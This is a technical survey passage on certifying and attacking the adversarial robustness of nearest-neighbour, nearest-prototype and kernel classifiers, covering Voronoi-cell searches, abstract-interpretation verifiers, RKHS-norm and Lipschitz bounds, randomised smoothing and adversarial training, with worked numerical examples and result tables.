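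The table gives the average ℓ2 results for 100 correctly classified test images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

| Method | What it gives | MNIST | Time | Fashion-MNIST | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bisector per x_j | Lower bound | 1.370 | 102 s | 1.073 | 101 s |
| All necessary programs | Exact radius | 1.491 | 178 s | 1.128 | 131 s |
| First program only | Upper bound | 1.530 | 44 s | 1.142 | 38 s |
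| Straight line to a nearby image with another label | Upper bound | 1.851 | 145 s | 1.446 | 116 s |

The quick certificate is 8% below the exact radius on MNIST and 5% below it on Fashion-MNIST, while the straight-line attack overestimates the radius by 24% and 28%. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed that the straight-line estimate can exceed the exact radius by any factor, although earlier work had assumed that the shortest attack always lies on such a line.

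They also measured errors under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. On MNIST, the attack and the certificate both gave the 1-NN rule an error of 27.1%, so its astuteness was 72.9%. A small convolutional neural network was more accurate without an attack, but an attack raised its error to 81.7%, and their verification method could not certify any test image. On Fashion-MNIST, the astuteness of 1-NN was only 21.8%, and the network's was at most 18.2%.

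### More than one neighbour

A k-NN prediction depends on which k training points are nearest, so each set of k training points has its own cell, the region where those points are the nearest ones. Yang and colleagues count up to C(n, k) cells (the number of ways to choose k points from n), each with up to k(n − k) linear constraints. With 1,000 training points, that is 1,000 cells for k = 1, about 166 million for k = 3 and about 8 trillion for k = 5. Many of these cells are empty, but an exact method still has to rule them out.

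Barceló and colleagues showed that, for Euclidean distance, an algorithm can find the nearest position with a different label in time n^O(k), which is polynomial for any fixed k. They also proved that the problem is W[1]-hard in k, so no algorithm can run in time that is a fixed power of n multiplied by a factor depending only on k, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Yang and colleagues proposed a region-based attack that works on any classifier whose prediction is constant on convex cells. The exact version finds the position closest to the input in every cell with a different label and keeps the nearest one. For larger k, a faster version searches at most one cell for each training point with another label. Every adversarial example it finds does change the label, but it can miss closer ones in the cells it skips.

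Wang, Liu and colleagues extended their certificate to k-NN with almost no extra computation. With two classes and k = 3, the adversary needs two of the three nearest training points to be from the other class, so one point of the predicted class can remain among them. For each x_j of the other class, the certificate therefore uses the second-largest bisector distance instead of the largest. It then takes the second-smallest of these values over all x_j, because two points of the other class must be among the nearest three. For general odd k, "second" becomes "(k + 1)/2-th".

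On MNIST images of the digits 0 and 8, the bounds for 1-NN were close, with an average lower bound of 2.27 and an average upper bound of 2.49. For k = 9, they were 2.18 and 3.79. The lower bound fell slightly as k grew while the upper bound rose, so it's unclear from these results whether using more neighbours made the classifier more robust.

### Searching outwards from the input

Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, search the cells in order of distance:

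1. Find the cell that contains x and measure the distance from x to each of its flat sides.
2. Put the sides in a queue, nearest first.
3. Take the nearest side from the queue and enter the cell behind it. Crossing a side replaces one of the k neighbours with another training point.
4. If the new cell has a different label, stop. The distance to the side just crossed is the exact robustness radius. Otherwise, add the new cell's sides to the queue and return to step 3.

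If the search reaches its time limit, the distance to the last side taken from the queue is a certified lower bound on the distance to a changed label, because the search has already found that crossing any closer side leaves the label unchanged.

The exact search is too slow for large datasets when k is above 1, mainly because finding all the sides of a cell is hard in high dimensions. Sitawarin and colleagues proved that when crossing a side brings in a new training point, that point's 1-NN cell must touch the 1-NN cell of at least one of the current k neighbours. This suggests looking nearby for new neighbours, so the fast version considers only the 20 or so training points closest to each current neighbour. It can miss cells, so its answer may not be exact and stopping early no longer gives a certificate. The adversarial examples it reports are still valid because it checks each one against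 the full training set.

The table compares the average length of the perturbations that different attacks found for 100 test inputs. Each value is an upper bound on the true average distance to a changed label, so the smallest in each row is the closest to it. The smoothed attack, from Sitawarin and Wagner's earlier work, replaces k-NN with a differentiable approximation and follows its gradient.

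| Data | k | Region-based | Quadratic programs | Smoothed | Outward search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover types, 54 features | 3 | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.193 | 0.145 |
| Two overlapping Gaussians, 20 features | 7 | 0.220 | 0.157 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Two Fashion-MNIST classes, 25 features | 7 | 0.233 | 0.201 | 0.166 | 0.169 |

On the overlapping Gaussians, the region-based attack makes 7-NN look about five times as robust as it is. When classes overlap, small cells with the other label lie close to most inputs, and an attack that checks only some of the cells misses them. The outward search found the shortest average perturbation on all seven datasets for k = 3 and k = 5, and on four of them for k = 7.

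That accuracy makes the outward search slower. For 100 inputs from the two Fashion-MNIST classes and k = 3, it took 6,427 seconds, compared with 272 seconds for the quadratic-program heuristic. For k = 1, all three geometric methods are exact and differ only in speed. On a dataset of 15,000 letters with 16 features, Wang, Liu and colleagues' solver took 78 seconds, the outward search about two hours and the region-based attack almost ten hours.

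### Checking a whole box at once

A simpler problem is to check whether any input within a fixed radius gets a different label. Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella (2024), in *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation*, run k-NN on the whole set of inputs within the radius at once. Abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification, replaces exact values with ranges that are certain to contain them. This produces a set that includes every label k-NN could give to an input within the radius. If the set contains only one label, the prediction is stable.

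Such a verifier is sound, meaning it never certifies an unstable input, but it can fail to certify a stable one. In the five-point example with k = 1 and r = 0.6, the distance from the perturbed input at 9 to the training point at 8 ranges from 0.4 to 1.6, and its distance to the point at 7 ranges from 1.4 to 2.6. Because these ranges overlap, the verifier cannot rule out that 7 is closer, although 7 is always exactly 1 farther away than 8. Comparing separate ranges works here only for r below 0.5, the same limit as the triangle certificate.

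To reduce this loss, Fassina and colleagues also use zonotopes, shapes that can represent how several quantities change together. They report that their method is precise and efficient on several standard datasets.

Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025), in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, developed a verifier that is both sound and complete, so it certifies every stable input and no others. It divides the set of allowed inputs into smaller boxes and uses a graph of which training points can be closer to the input than others. In their tests, it certified significantly more inputs than earlier verifiers and still scaled to widely used datasets. Such a verifier removes the uncertainty seen in the wide bounds for k = 9, at least where it finishes in reasonable time.

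### Nearest-prototype classifiers

A nearest-prototype classifier works like 1-NN but stores a small set of learned points, called prototypes, instead of the whole training set. All the formulas for 1-NN apply, and they take less computation because there are fewer points.

In 2020, Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann used the triangle certificate to certify such classifiers. Voráček and Hein proved that the bisector certificate is at least as good whenever the classifier and the adversary use the same norm. They compared the two on an MNIST classifier with 400 prototypes per digit. The average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.39 with the triangle inequality and 1.86 with bisectors. Requiring the adversary to keep pixel values between 0 and 1 raised the bisector average to 1.96. The average exact radius was 1.99. The triangle certificate does badly here because the prototypes of different classes nearest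 to an image can be much closer to each other than to the image.

Certifying all 10,000 test images against ℓ2 changes took 33 seconds with the improved bisector bound, while the exact calculation took about half a second per image. Because the bound is so quick to compute, Voráček and Hein could also use it to train the prototypes, moving them to increase the average certified radius. They capped each image's contribution so that a few images with very large radii wouldn't dominate the average.

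The 2022 results below give the exact percentage of MNIST test images that each classifier labels correctly under every ℓ2 change up to the given size.

| Classifier | No change | 1.5 | 1.58 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 97.3 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 56.1 |
| Saralajew and colleagues' prototypes | 95.8 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| 1-NN | 96.9 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 23.7 |

At radius 1.58, the triangle certificate guaranteed an astuteness of only 34.4% for Saralajew and colleagues' classifier, about half the true value. The best neural network with a deterministic certificate in the comparison reached 62.8%. Randomised smoothing, which certifies a network with high probability by averaging its predictions over random noise, reached 81.8% at radius 1.5, but the same version certified nothing at radius 2.

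Prototypes learned for robustness also did much better than 1-NN under perturbation, although 1-NN was almost as accurate on unperturbed images. 1-NN has to keep every training image, however awkwardly placed, whereas training can position prototypes to leave larger margins around the data.

Euclidean prototypes are less useful for colour photographs. Saralajew and colleagues' classifier labelled only 48.6% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A common remedy is to pass each image through a neural network and compare the network's outputs, called embeddings, with the prototypes. The certificate then applies to the embedding and not to the image, which is also the problem with gaps measured between network features.

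*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves that if the network stretches distances from x by at most a factor L, a certified radius of ε in the embedding gives a certified radius of ε/L in the input. Reducing L does not automatically enlarge the input radius, because it also brings the embeddings closer together and so reduces ε.

The hard part is ensuring that L holds for every possible change. Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to training images and penalise the network when it stretches the resulting distances by more than 0.032. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs exceeded this limit on MNIST and 95% did on CIFAR-10. Even if every pair had stayed within it, random noise would rarely have tested the worst direction. Khan and colleagues therefore describe their robustness results as empirical rather than certified.

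On MNIST, their constrained classifier kept about 53% accuracy under a gradient-based attack with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.2, while the unconstrained ones fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, a different attack required the same average ℓ2 change, 0.194, to defeat the prototype classifier with or without the constraint. They also report that in preliminary tests they mistakenly used an attack designed to increase the training penalty as well as the classification error, which weakened the attack and made the classifier look much more robust than it was.

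### The limits of a certificate

A certified prediction is stable but may still be wrong. In the five-point example, an input at 5 gets label 1 and keeps it under any move shorter than 1, even if its correct label is 0. The share of inputs in a labelled test set that are both certified and correctly classified is a lower bound on astuteness for that set. For a new input without a known label, the radius doesn't show whether the prediction is correct.

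The certified radius also depends on the norm. An ℓ2 radius of 1.58 for a 28 by 28 image covers every ℓ∞ change only up to 1.58/28, or 0.056, because an ℓ∞ change can alter all 784 pixels at once. Such conversions can greatly understate the ℓ∞ radius, and calculating it directly gives a larger value. Voráček and Hein's prototypes classify 85.8% of MNIST test images correctly under every ℓ∞ change up to 0.1, although some of those changes have an ℓ2 length of 2.8.

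None of these norms captures every change that people would consider harmless. Suppose a vertical stroke in a digit, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, is moved one pixel to the side. Twenty pixels turn black and twenty turn white, which is an ℓ2 change of √40, or about 6.3. The digit looks almost the same, but the change is about four times the radii in the table.

A classifier certified under a distance closer to human perception can still be vulnerable to small pixel changes. Voráček and Hein also certified a CIFAR-10 classifier using LPIPS, a distance between images based on the features a neural network extracts from them. The classifier was 80.3% accurate, and its certified accuracy was 40.5% at the LPIPS radius they used to compare it with earlier work. ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255 reduced its accuracy to 2%, and attacks of size 8/255 reduced it to zero.

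## What a kernel's smoothness guarantees

A nearest-neighbour rule has a boundary made of flat pieces, so its robustness radius can be computed exactly. A kernel machine's boundary is the curved surface where its score f(x) = Σ α_i K(x, x_i) crosses zero, and finding the nearest point on that surface is usually intractable. Certificates for kernel machines instead use a bound on how fast the score can change. If the score at x is 1 and changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, the label cannot change within a distance of 0.2 from x.

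The RKHS norm provides such a limit. For a trained machine it follows directly from the coefficients:

‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j K(x_i, x_j).

### From the norm to a safe radius

A kernel defines its own distance between inputs,

d_K(x, z) = √( K(x, x) + K(z, z) − 2K(x, z) ),

and every function in its space satisfies

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖f‖ d_K(x, z).

This holds because f(x) is the inner product of f with the function K(·, x). The difference f(x) − f(z) is then the inner product of f with K(·, x) − K(·, z), whose norm is d_K(x, z), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |f(x) − f(z)| is at most ‖f‖ d_K(x, z). Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, presents this well-known result and derives what it implies for ordinary distance.

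Let t be the Euclidean distance between x and z. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−t²/(2σ²)) with length scale σ, the squared kernel distance is 2 − 2exp(−t²/(2σ²)), which is at most t²/σ². Therefore

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖f‖ t/σ,

and the label is safe within |f(x)|σ/‖f‖. With a score of 1, σ = 2 and a norm of 10, the safe radius is 0.2.

For the Laplace kernel exp(−t/σ), the squared kernel distance is 2 − 2exp(−t/σ), which is at most 2t/σ. The bound now grows with the square root of the distance:

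|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(2t/σ).

With the Laplace kernel, the label cannot change if the input moves less than σf(x)²/(2‖f‖²), which is only 0.01 for the same numbers. A move of 0.01 can change the Laplace score by up to 1, but the Gaussian score by at most 0.05.

The difference comes from the shape of the kernel near zero distance, where the Gaussian is flat and the Laplace kernel has a sharp peak. Fiedler proves more generally that if a kernel is Hölder smooth with some exponent, the functions in its space are Hölder smooth with at least half that exponent. The Laplace kernel has exponent 1, so its functions are only guaranteed exponent 1/2.

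If only the score and the norm are known, neither radius can be much larger. For a norm of 10 and a score of 1 at x, some function reaches zero at a distance of 0.2005 with the Gaussian kernel and 0.01005 with the Laplace kernel. Trained classifiers are rarely this worst case. For example, a Gaussian-kernel classifier with a single training point at 0 and coefficient 1 has a positive score everywhere, so its label never changes. Yet at x = 6 with σ = 2, its score is 0.011 and the certified radius is only 0.022. The Gaussian formula also can never certify a radius larger than σ, because a score without an added constant cannot exceed the norm.

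### Why norms from different kernels are not comparable

A norm of 10 means something different in each space, and the same data lead to different norms, so the radii of 0.2 and 0.01 do not show that Gaussian machines are 20 times as robust as Laplace machines. The table shows the smallest-norm functions that score +1 and −1 at two training points 0.2 apart, with σ = 2. Both functions cross zero halfway, so the true robustness radius at each training point is 0.1.

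| Kernel | RKHS norm | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 20.0 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| Laplace | 4.6 | 0.048 | 0.1 |

The Laplace certificate is now about half the Gaussian one, even though the two classifiers have the same boundary. A different calculation recovers most of the loss. Each term of a Laplace score changes by at most |α_i|t/σ, so the whole score changes by at most t Σ|α_i|/σ. Here the coefficients are ±10.5, which gives a certified radius of 0.095. With thousands of training points, Σ|α_i| can be very large, and the bound on the score's change grows with it. Which kernel withstands attacks better in practice has to be measured.

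### Close pairs and large norms

Fitting training points that lie close together but have opposite labels requires a large norm, which weakens a certificate based on the norm. Suppose a machine scores +1 and −1 at two points 2r apart. The score changes by 2 over a distance of 2r, so its slope must be at least 1/r somewhere between them. A Gaussian machine's slope is at most ‖f‖/σ, so its norm must be at least σ/r. For the Laplace kernel, the same argument gives a norm of at least √(σ/r). Shrinking the scores does not change the certified radius, because halving every score also halves the norm.

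The norm is a single number for the whole space, so one close pair of training points with opposite labels can affect the certificate everywhere. Suppose a mislabelled training point lies 0.02 from a correctly labelled one. If a Gaussian kernel machine with σ = 2 fits both with scores of ±1, its norm is at least 200. An input with score 1 then has a certified radius of at most 0.01, however far it is from the mislabelled point. Label noise therefore weakens the guarantee even in regions where it has not damaged the classifier. With a stronger penalty on the norm, the machine can leave the mislabelled point unfitted.

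A gap between the classes removes such pairs but does not ensure a norm near σ/r. When the classes are more than 2r apart, the scaled difference of distances used earlier separates them with a slope of at most 1/r. That function has kinks, so it is not in a Gaussian kernel's space, where every function is infinitely differentiable. A function in that space can approximate it closely, but its norm may have to be far larger than σ/r.

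### The slope of a kernel average

A kernel average has no RKHS norm to control, but its slope has a simple formula. Write its Gaussian weights as proportional to exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/(2h²)). (This is the earlier kernel exp(−u²) with the bandwidth rescaled by √2.) Let p(x) = Σ w_i y_i be the weighted average of the 0/1 labels and x̄ = Σ w_i x_i the weighted average of the training positions. Differentiating a weight gives

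∇w_i = w_i (x_i − x̄)/h²,

and therefore

∇p(x) = (1/h²) Σ w_i (x_i − x̄) y_i.

The sum is the weighted covariance of labels and positions. It is zero if every training point with nonzero weight has the same label, and small if the two labels are thoroughly mixed. The average is therefore steep only where the labels change systematically from one side to the other.

A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and 0/1 labels have a standard deviation of at most 1/2. If the training points are dense and evenly spread, their positions have a weighted standard deviation of about h in every direction, so the slope is at most about 1/(2h).

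Unlike the accuracy theorems, this bound does not assume that η changes slowly. Averaging at a fixed bandwidth produces a slowly changing estimate even if η jumps or the labels are random. Consistency usually requires h to shrink, which weakens the guarantee. The limit on the slope rises from 5 at h = 0.1 to 50 at h = 0.01.

It also depends on the even spread. Suppose half the training points are at −1 with label 0 and half at 1 with label 1, and let h = 0.1. Then

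p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−200x)),

which has a slope of 50 at x = 0, ten times the limit for evenly spread data. At −1, p is almost exactly 0, so it has to rise by 0.5 before the label changes. Dividing 0.5 by the steepest slope gives a certified radius of 0.01, although the true radius is 1. The steep part lies in the middle of the gap, far from any input. A global limit on the slope can therefore badly understate robustness in exactly the separated case where a Gaussian kernel average does best.

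The calculated radius also depends on the choice of score. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal 200x in this example. They are −200 at x = −1 and change by 200 per unit of distance, so the same calculation gives the true radius of 1.

### The link to randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can make any classifier smooth, including one with an erratic boundary. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, runs the original classifier on many noisy copies, and predicts the most common label. If that label has probability p and there are two classes, the prediction is safe within

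σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 when p = 0.9 and 0.58 when p = 0.99.

For a given p, the most fragile original classifier is one with a flat boundary. Moving the input a distance t straight towards that boundary lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), which reaches 1/2 at t = σΦ⁻¹(p). *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified neural networks, describes the result as a Lipschitz certificate. For any original classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

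A Gaussian kernel average can do nearly the same thing. With dense, evenly spread training points, p(x) approaches the average of η(x + noise), where the noise has standard deviation h. The smoothing result applies to any original function with values between 0 and 1, including η, so the label is safe within a distance of hΦ⁻¹(q), where q is the larger of p(x) and 1 − p(x). For example, if η jumps from 0 to 1 at the origin, then p(x) = Φ(x/h). At x = 0.1 with h = 0.1, this gives q = 0.84 and a radius of 0.1, equal to the distance to the jump.

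The analogy requires the input density to be nearly constant wherever training points have appreciable weight, both before and after the adversary moves the input. Otherwise crowded regions count for more than they would under Gaussian noise. In the example with inputs at −1 and 1, the wrong label has a weight of only about exp(−200) at −1, so the formula falsely certifies a radius of hΦ⁻¹(q) = 1.98, almost twice the true radius.

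The training set must also be large enough for the label average to be accurate at every position the adversary can reach. Randomised smoothing needs an estimate of p only at the input, because the smoothing result covers the positions around it. It can also run the original classifier on any noisy copy of the input, while a kernel average has labels only at the training points. For a 28 by 28 image, noise with σ = 0.25 moves the input by about 7 in ℓ2 distance, and few training sets contain images in every direction the noise can take.

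Brau and colleagues explain that randomised smoothing usually has to estimate the smoothed probability from random samples, because it can't be calculated exactly. Its certificates therefore hold only with high probability, and using more samples makes each prediction slower.

### Local bounds on the slope

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, avoid the problem of steep slopes far from the input. For two classes and a differentiable score f, their certified radius is

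max over R of min( |f(x)| / S(R), R ),

where S(R) is the steepest slope within distance R of x. Within that ball, the score cannot reach zero before the adversary has moved |f(x)|/S(R). Nothing is known about the slope outside it, so the certificate can't exceed R. A small R gives a small S(R) but a low cap, and the method searches for the best compromise.

In the example with inputs at −1 and 1, the score is p − 1/2. Its steepest slope within 0.97 of −1 is about 0.49, so the local certificate is 0.97, compared with 0.01 from the global slope.

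The difficulty is calculating S(R). For a Gaussian machine, the squared slope at z is

(1/σ⁴) Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j (z − x_i)·(z − x_j) K(z, x_i) K(z, x_j).

Hein and Andriushchenko bound each term by its worst value anywhere in the ball. Different terms take their worst values at different positions, so the total can be far above the true S(R), and Hein and Andriushchenko describe the result as not very tight. The bound is also slow to compute, so they calculated it only for their best parameter settings. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the sum has 3.6 billion terms for each test image and each trial value of R, and more than two classes require a separate bound for each rival class.

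In tests of neural networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the guarantee from a global bound on the slope averaged between 13% and 69% of the guarantee from a local bound, depending on the dataset and training method. These figures do not show how much kernel machines would gain from local bounds.

The same work proposes a training penalty to replace the RKHS norm. The cross-Lipschitz penalty averages the squared differences between the slopes of the class scores at the training points. With two classes, it is proportional to

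(1/n) Σ_i ‖∇f(x_i)‖².

For a kernel machine, this penalty is a convex function of the coefficients, so training remains a convex problem. The RKHS norm of a Gaussian kernel also penalises higher derivatives, which Hein and Andriushchenko consider irrelevant to robustness. In their MNIST experiments, the new penalty made Gaussian machines more accurate and harder to attack.

The penalty allows the score to be flat at two nearby training points and steep between them. Good robust classifiers often have this shape, with nearly constant scores within each class and a sharp change between classes. A low penalty improves the classifier but does not limit the slope at new inputs, so a certificate still requires a bound on S(R).

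### A bound on adversarial risk

Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, use the norm to bound the adversarial risk on new inputs instead of certifying them one at a time. Recode the labels as −1 and +1, so that yf(x) is positive when the classifier is right. For a Gaussian kernel with length scale σ, their result implies that, with high probability over the training set,

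adversarial risk ≤ share of training points with yf(x) < γ + 2r‖f‖/σ, plus a term of order ‖f‖/(γ√n),

for every f in the space and every γ > 0, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The argument starts from the norm certificate, which guarantees that no move of length r can make the classifier wrong if yf(x) is at least r‖f‖/σ. The adversarial risk is therefore at most the share of new inputs with a smaller yf(x). Standard learning theory bounds that share by the corresponding share of training points, with γ as a safety margin. The factor of 2 is there because the norm is known only after training, and the proof rounds it up to a power of two. If training keeps the norm below a limit fixed in advance, that limit replaces 2‖f‖ in the threshold.

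For a norm of 10, σ = 2, r = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, a training point counts against the classifier if yf(x) is below 1.5. With 60,000 training points and the constant set to 1, the last term adds 0.08 to the bound. With a norm of 200, the last term alone is 1.6, so the bound is useless. The calculation requires only the training scores and the norm, but the bound is loose because it uses a single norm for the whole space.

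Bietti and colleagues developed the bound for neural networks, which they treated as members of a kernel's function space. A network's norm cannot be calculated in practice, so they bracketed it between lower and upper estimates. For networks trained on adversarial examples, the lower estimate fell while the upper one rose. They suggest that such networks may be stable only near the training data. The norm of an ordinary kernel machine can be calculated exactly because it is a finite sum.

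### Controlling the Lipschitz constant directly

The norm bound covers every function with a given norm. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, use more information about the particular function. They form a d by d matrix M whose entries are the RKHS inner products of the partial derivatives of f. For kernels with K(x, x) = 1, the slope satisfies

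‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ √λ_max(M) at every x,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Each partial derivative at x is an inner product with K(·, x), a function with norm 1. Replacing K(·, x) by the worst function with norm 1 gives the eigenvalue. The bound is loose when that worst function does not correspond to any actual input.

For the Gaussian kernel, M has an exact formula:

M = (‖f‖²/σ²) I − (1/σ⁴) Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j K(x_i, x_j) (x_i − x_j)(x_i − x_j)ᵀ,

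where I is the identity matrix. The second part can lower or raise the bound, depending on the signs of the coefficients. The table shows the effect for two training points 2 apart on a line, with σ = 2.

| Coefficients | Steepest slope | Norm bound, ‖f‖/σ | Eigenvalue bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 0.475 | 0.896 | 0.707 |
| +1 and −1 | 0.441 | 0.443 | 0.707 |

The eigenvalue bound is smaller when the coefficients have the same sign, and the norm bound is smaller when they have opposite signs, as they often do on either side of a class boundary. Both bounds are valid, so a certificate can use the smaller one.

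Cranko and colleagues found the eigenvalue bound much tighter than the norm bound in a test on 100 random classifiers, each built from 100 MNIST images. For the Gaussian kernel, the test exaggerated the difference because their norm bound was too large by a factor of σ. They multiplied the norm by the larger of 1/σ and 1, although 1/σ is enough, and they set σ to the median distance between images, which is well above 1 for MNIST.

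With the correct factor, the eigenvalue bound could not have been tighter in that test. The differences between 100 images span at most 99 of the 784 dimensions. In any direction perpendicular to all of them, the second part of M is zero and the first part gives exactly ‖f‖²/σ². The separate comparison for the inverse kernel does not have this problem.

The stronger reason to use the eigenvalue is that training can then limit the slope separately from the norm. Requiring λ_max(M) to be at most L² is a convex constraint on the coefficients. Checking the slope at random positions instead could take on the order of (1/ε)^d samples for an error of ε in d dimensions. Cranko and colleagues estimate M by sampling one coordinate at a time, which for Gaussian kernels takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, almost regardless of the dimension. The exact Gaussian formula needs no samples, but the computation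 it requires grows with the square of the number of training points.

Their experiments used a faster method, which repeatedly searches for the steepest position and adds it to the sample. The search can miss positions steeper than those it finds, and they left its theoretical analysis for future work. They set L to 100 for ℓ2 attacks. With more than two classes, the standard certificate for ℓ2 changes is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2 L, so certifying a change of length 1 at that limit would take a gap of about 141.

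A Lipschitz constant also limits the average loss under attack. Cranko and colleagues proved that

average loss under attack ≤ average loss + r × Lipschitz constant of the loss.

The right-hand side also covers a stronger adversary, who can move some inputs further than r as long as the average move is at most r. For the support vector machine's loss, the Lipschitz constant is at most that of f. If f has a Lipschitz constant of 5 and r = 0.1, an attack can therefore add at most 0.5 to the average loss.

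### Lipschitz certificates in 2026

Much of the current work on Lipschitz certificates concerns neural networks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best current methods for certifying against ℓ2 changes. In a Lipschitz network, every layer stretches distances by at most a known factor, usually 1, and the product of these factors bounds the network's slope. Certifying a prediction then takes only one run of the network. In a kernel machine, the norm bounds the slope, but its size depends on how hard the training labels are to fit.

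In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to billions of parameters. Their best CIFAR-10 network, trained with additional synthetic images, correctly classified 92.7% of unperturbed test images. It certified correct labels for 81.7% of them at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 and for 55.8% at 0.42. On ImageNet, a network with 2 billion parameters had an accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1.

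Computational errors can invalidate a certificate. Brau and colleagues warn that a common way to estimate a layer's stretching factor approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a Lipschitz constant and too large a radius. Rounding can also cause errors, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, corrects for rounding by separately bounding how far a network's rounded outputs can differ from the exact ones anywhere in the perturbation ball.

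When differently labelled training points are close together, a kernel machine's coefficients are large and have opposite signs, so its squared norm is a small difference between large numbers. If rounding error makes the computed norm too small, the certified radius is too large.

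## Kernel machines under attack: training methods and measurements

Certified radii for kernel machines are often far below the true robustness radius, so most practical evidence about their robustness comes from attacks. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, credit Biggio and colleagues (2013) with the first use of gradient descent for such attacks. The method starts at a test input and repeatedly steps in the direction in which the current label's score falls fastest, until the label changes.

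*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) had already linked the usual norm penalty to robustness against an adversary who moves the training points by a total distance of at most c. For a linear score w·x + b that cannot separate the classes, the worst attack moves one misclassified point by the full distance c, which raises the total loss by c‖w‖. Training against this adversary is therefore the same as adding a penalty c‖w‖. However, the limit c applies to the whole training set, whereas an adversary who can move each of 1,000 inputs by r can move them by a total of 1,000r.

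Han and Rubinstein found that a short length scale seemed to protect Gaussian support vector machines. Reducing the length scale σ from 7.1 to 2 cut the share of handwritten 3s that gradient descent could alter to be classified as 4s from 100% to 14.8%, while accuracy stayed at 99.5%.

A two-point example shows how this can happen without any gain in robustness. The training point at (0, 0) has label 1 and coefficient +1, and the one at (4, 0) has label 0 and coefficient −1. For any σ, the boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, so an input at (0, 1) has a robustness radius of 2. With σ = 4, the score falls fastest almost directly towards the boundary, and the attack succeeds. With σ = 0.5, the far point's kernel value is about 10⁻¹⁴ times the near point's, so the score falls fastest straight up, away from the near point, and the attack never reaches the boundary.

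Han and Rubinstein fixed this by following the gradient of the ratio of the two highest class scores. In the example, the ratio of the two kernel values always falls fastest in the direction from the near point to the far one, however small both values are. On all ten MNIST digits with σ = 1, the new attack raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%, with input changes of about the same size. On another set of digits it reached only 71%, because the second-highest score was negative and the ratio was no longer useful for choosing a direction.

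### Training against changes in feature space

Training a kernel machine against the worst change to each training input is hard, because finding that change is itself a hard problem. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, replace it with an easier one. A kernel machine's score at x is the inner product of f with the function K(·, x), known as the features of x. Their adversary changes the features directly, by any d with norm at most δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this changes the score by at most δ‖f‖, and a d that points along f achieves it. For squared loss, the worst case is therefore exactly

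( |y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖ )².

Moving an input also shifts its feature vector by the kernel distance between the old and new positions. If that distance is at most δ for every allowed move, the formula is an upper bound on the loss under the real attack.

The training problem is convex, and Ribeiro and colleagues solve it by fitting ridge regression repeatedly. After each fit, a training point with error e gets the weight 1 + δ‖f‖/|e|, and the new ridge penalty is

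λ = δ² + δ × (average |e|) / ‖f‖.

Noisier data produce larger errors, which increase the penalty. The method can therefore use a default δ proportional to 1/√n that doesn't depend on the noise level, whereas ridge regression needs a λ tuned to it.

The table gives results for predicting the age of abalone from physical measurements. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and an R² of 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average age.

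| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 changes up to 0.1 | ℓ∞ changes up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, tuned λ | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space, default δ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input changes, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training on perturbed inputs barely improved on ridge regression, even though the tests also perturbed inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest this is because the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. The size of the training perturbations may also matter, but it is unclear because the text gives a radius of 0.05 and the table gives 0.1. On the other four datasets, the default method matched ridge regression without an attack and did better under the larger ℓ∞ attack, though the gap was small on the diabetes data (0.20 against 0.15).

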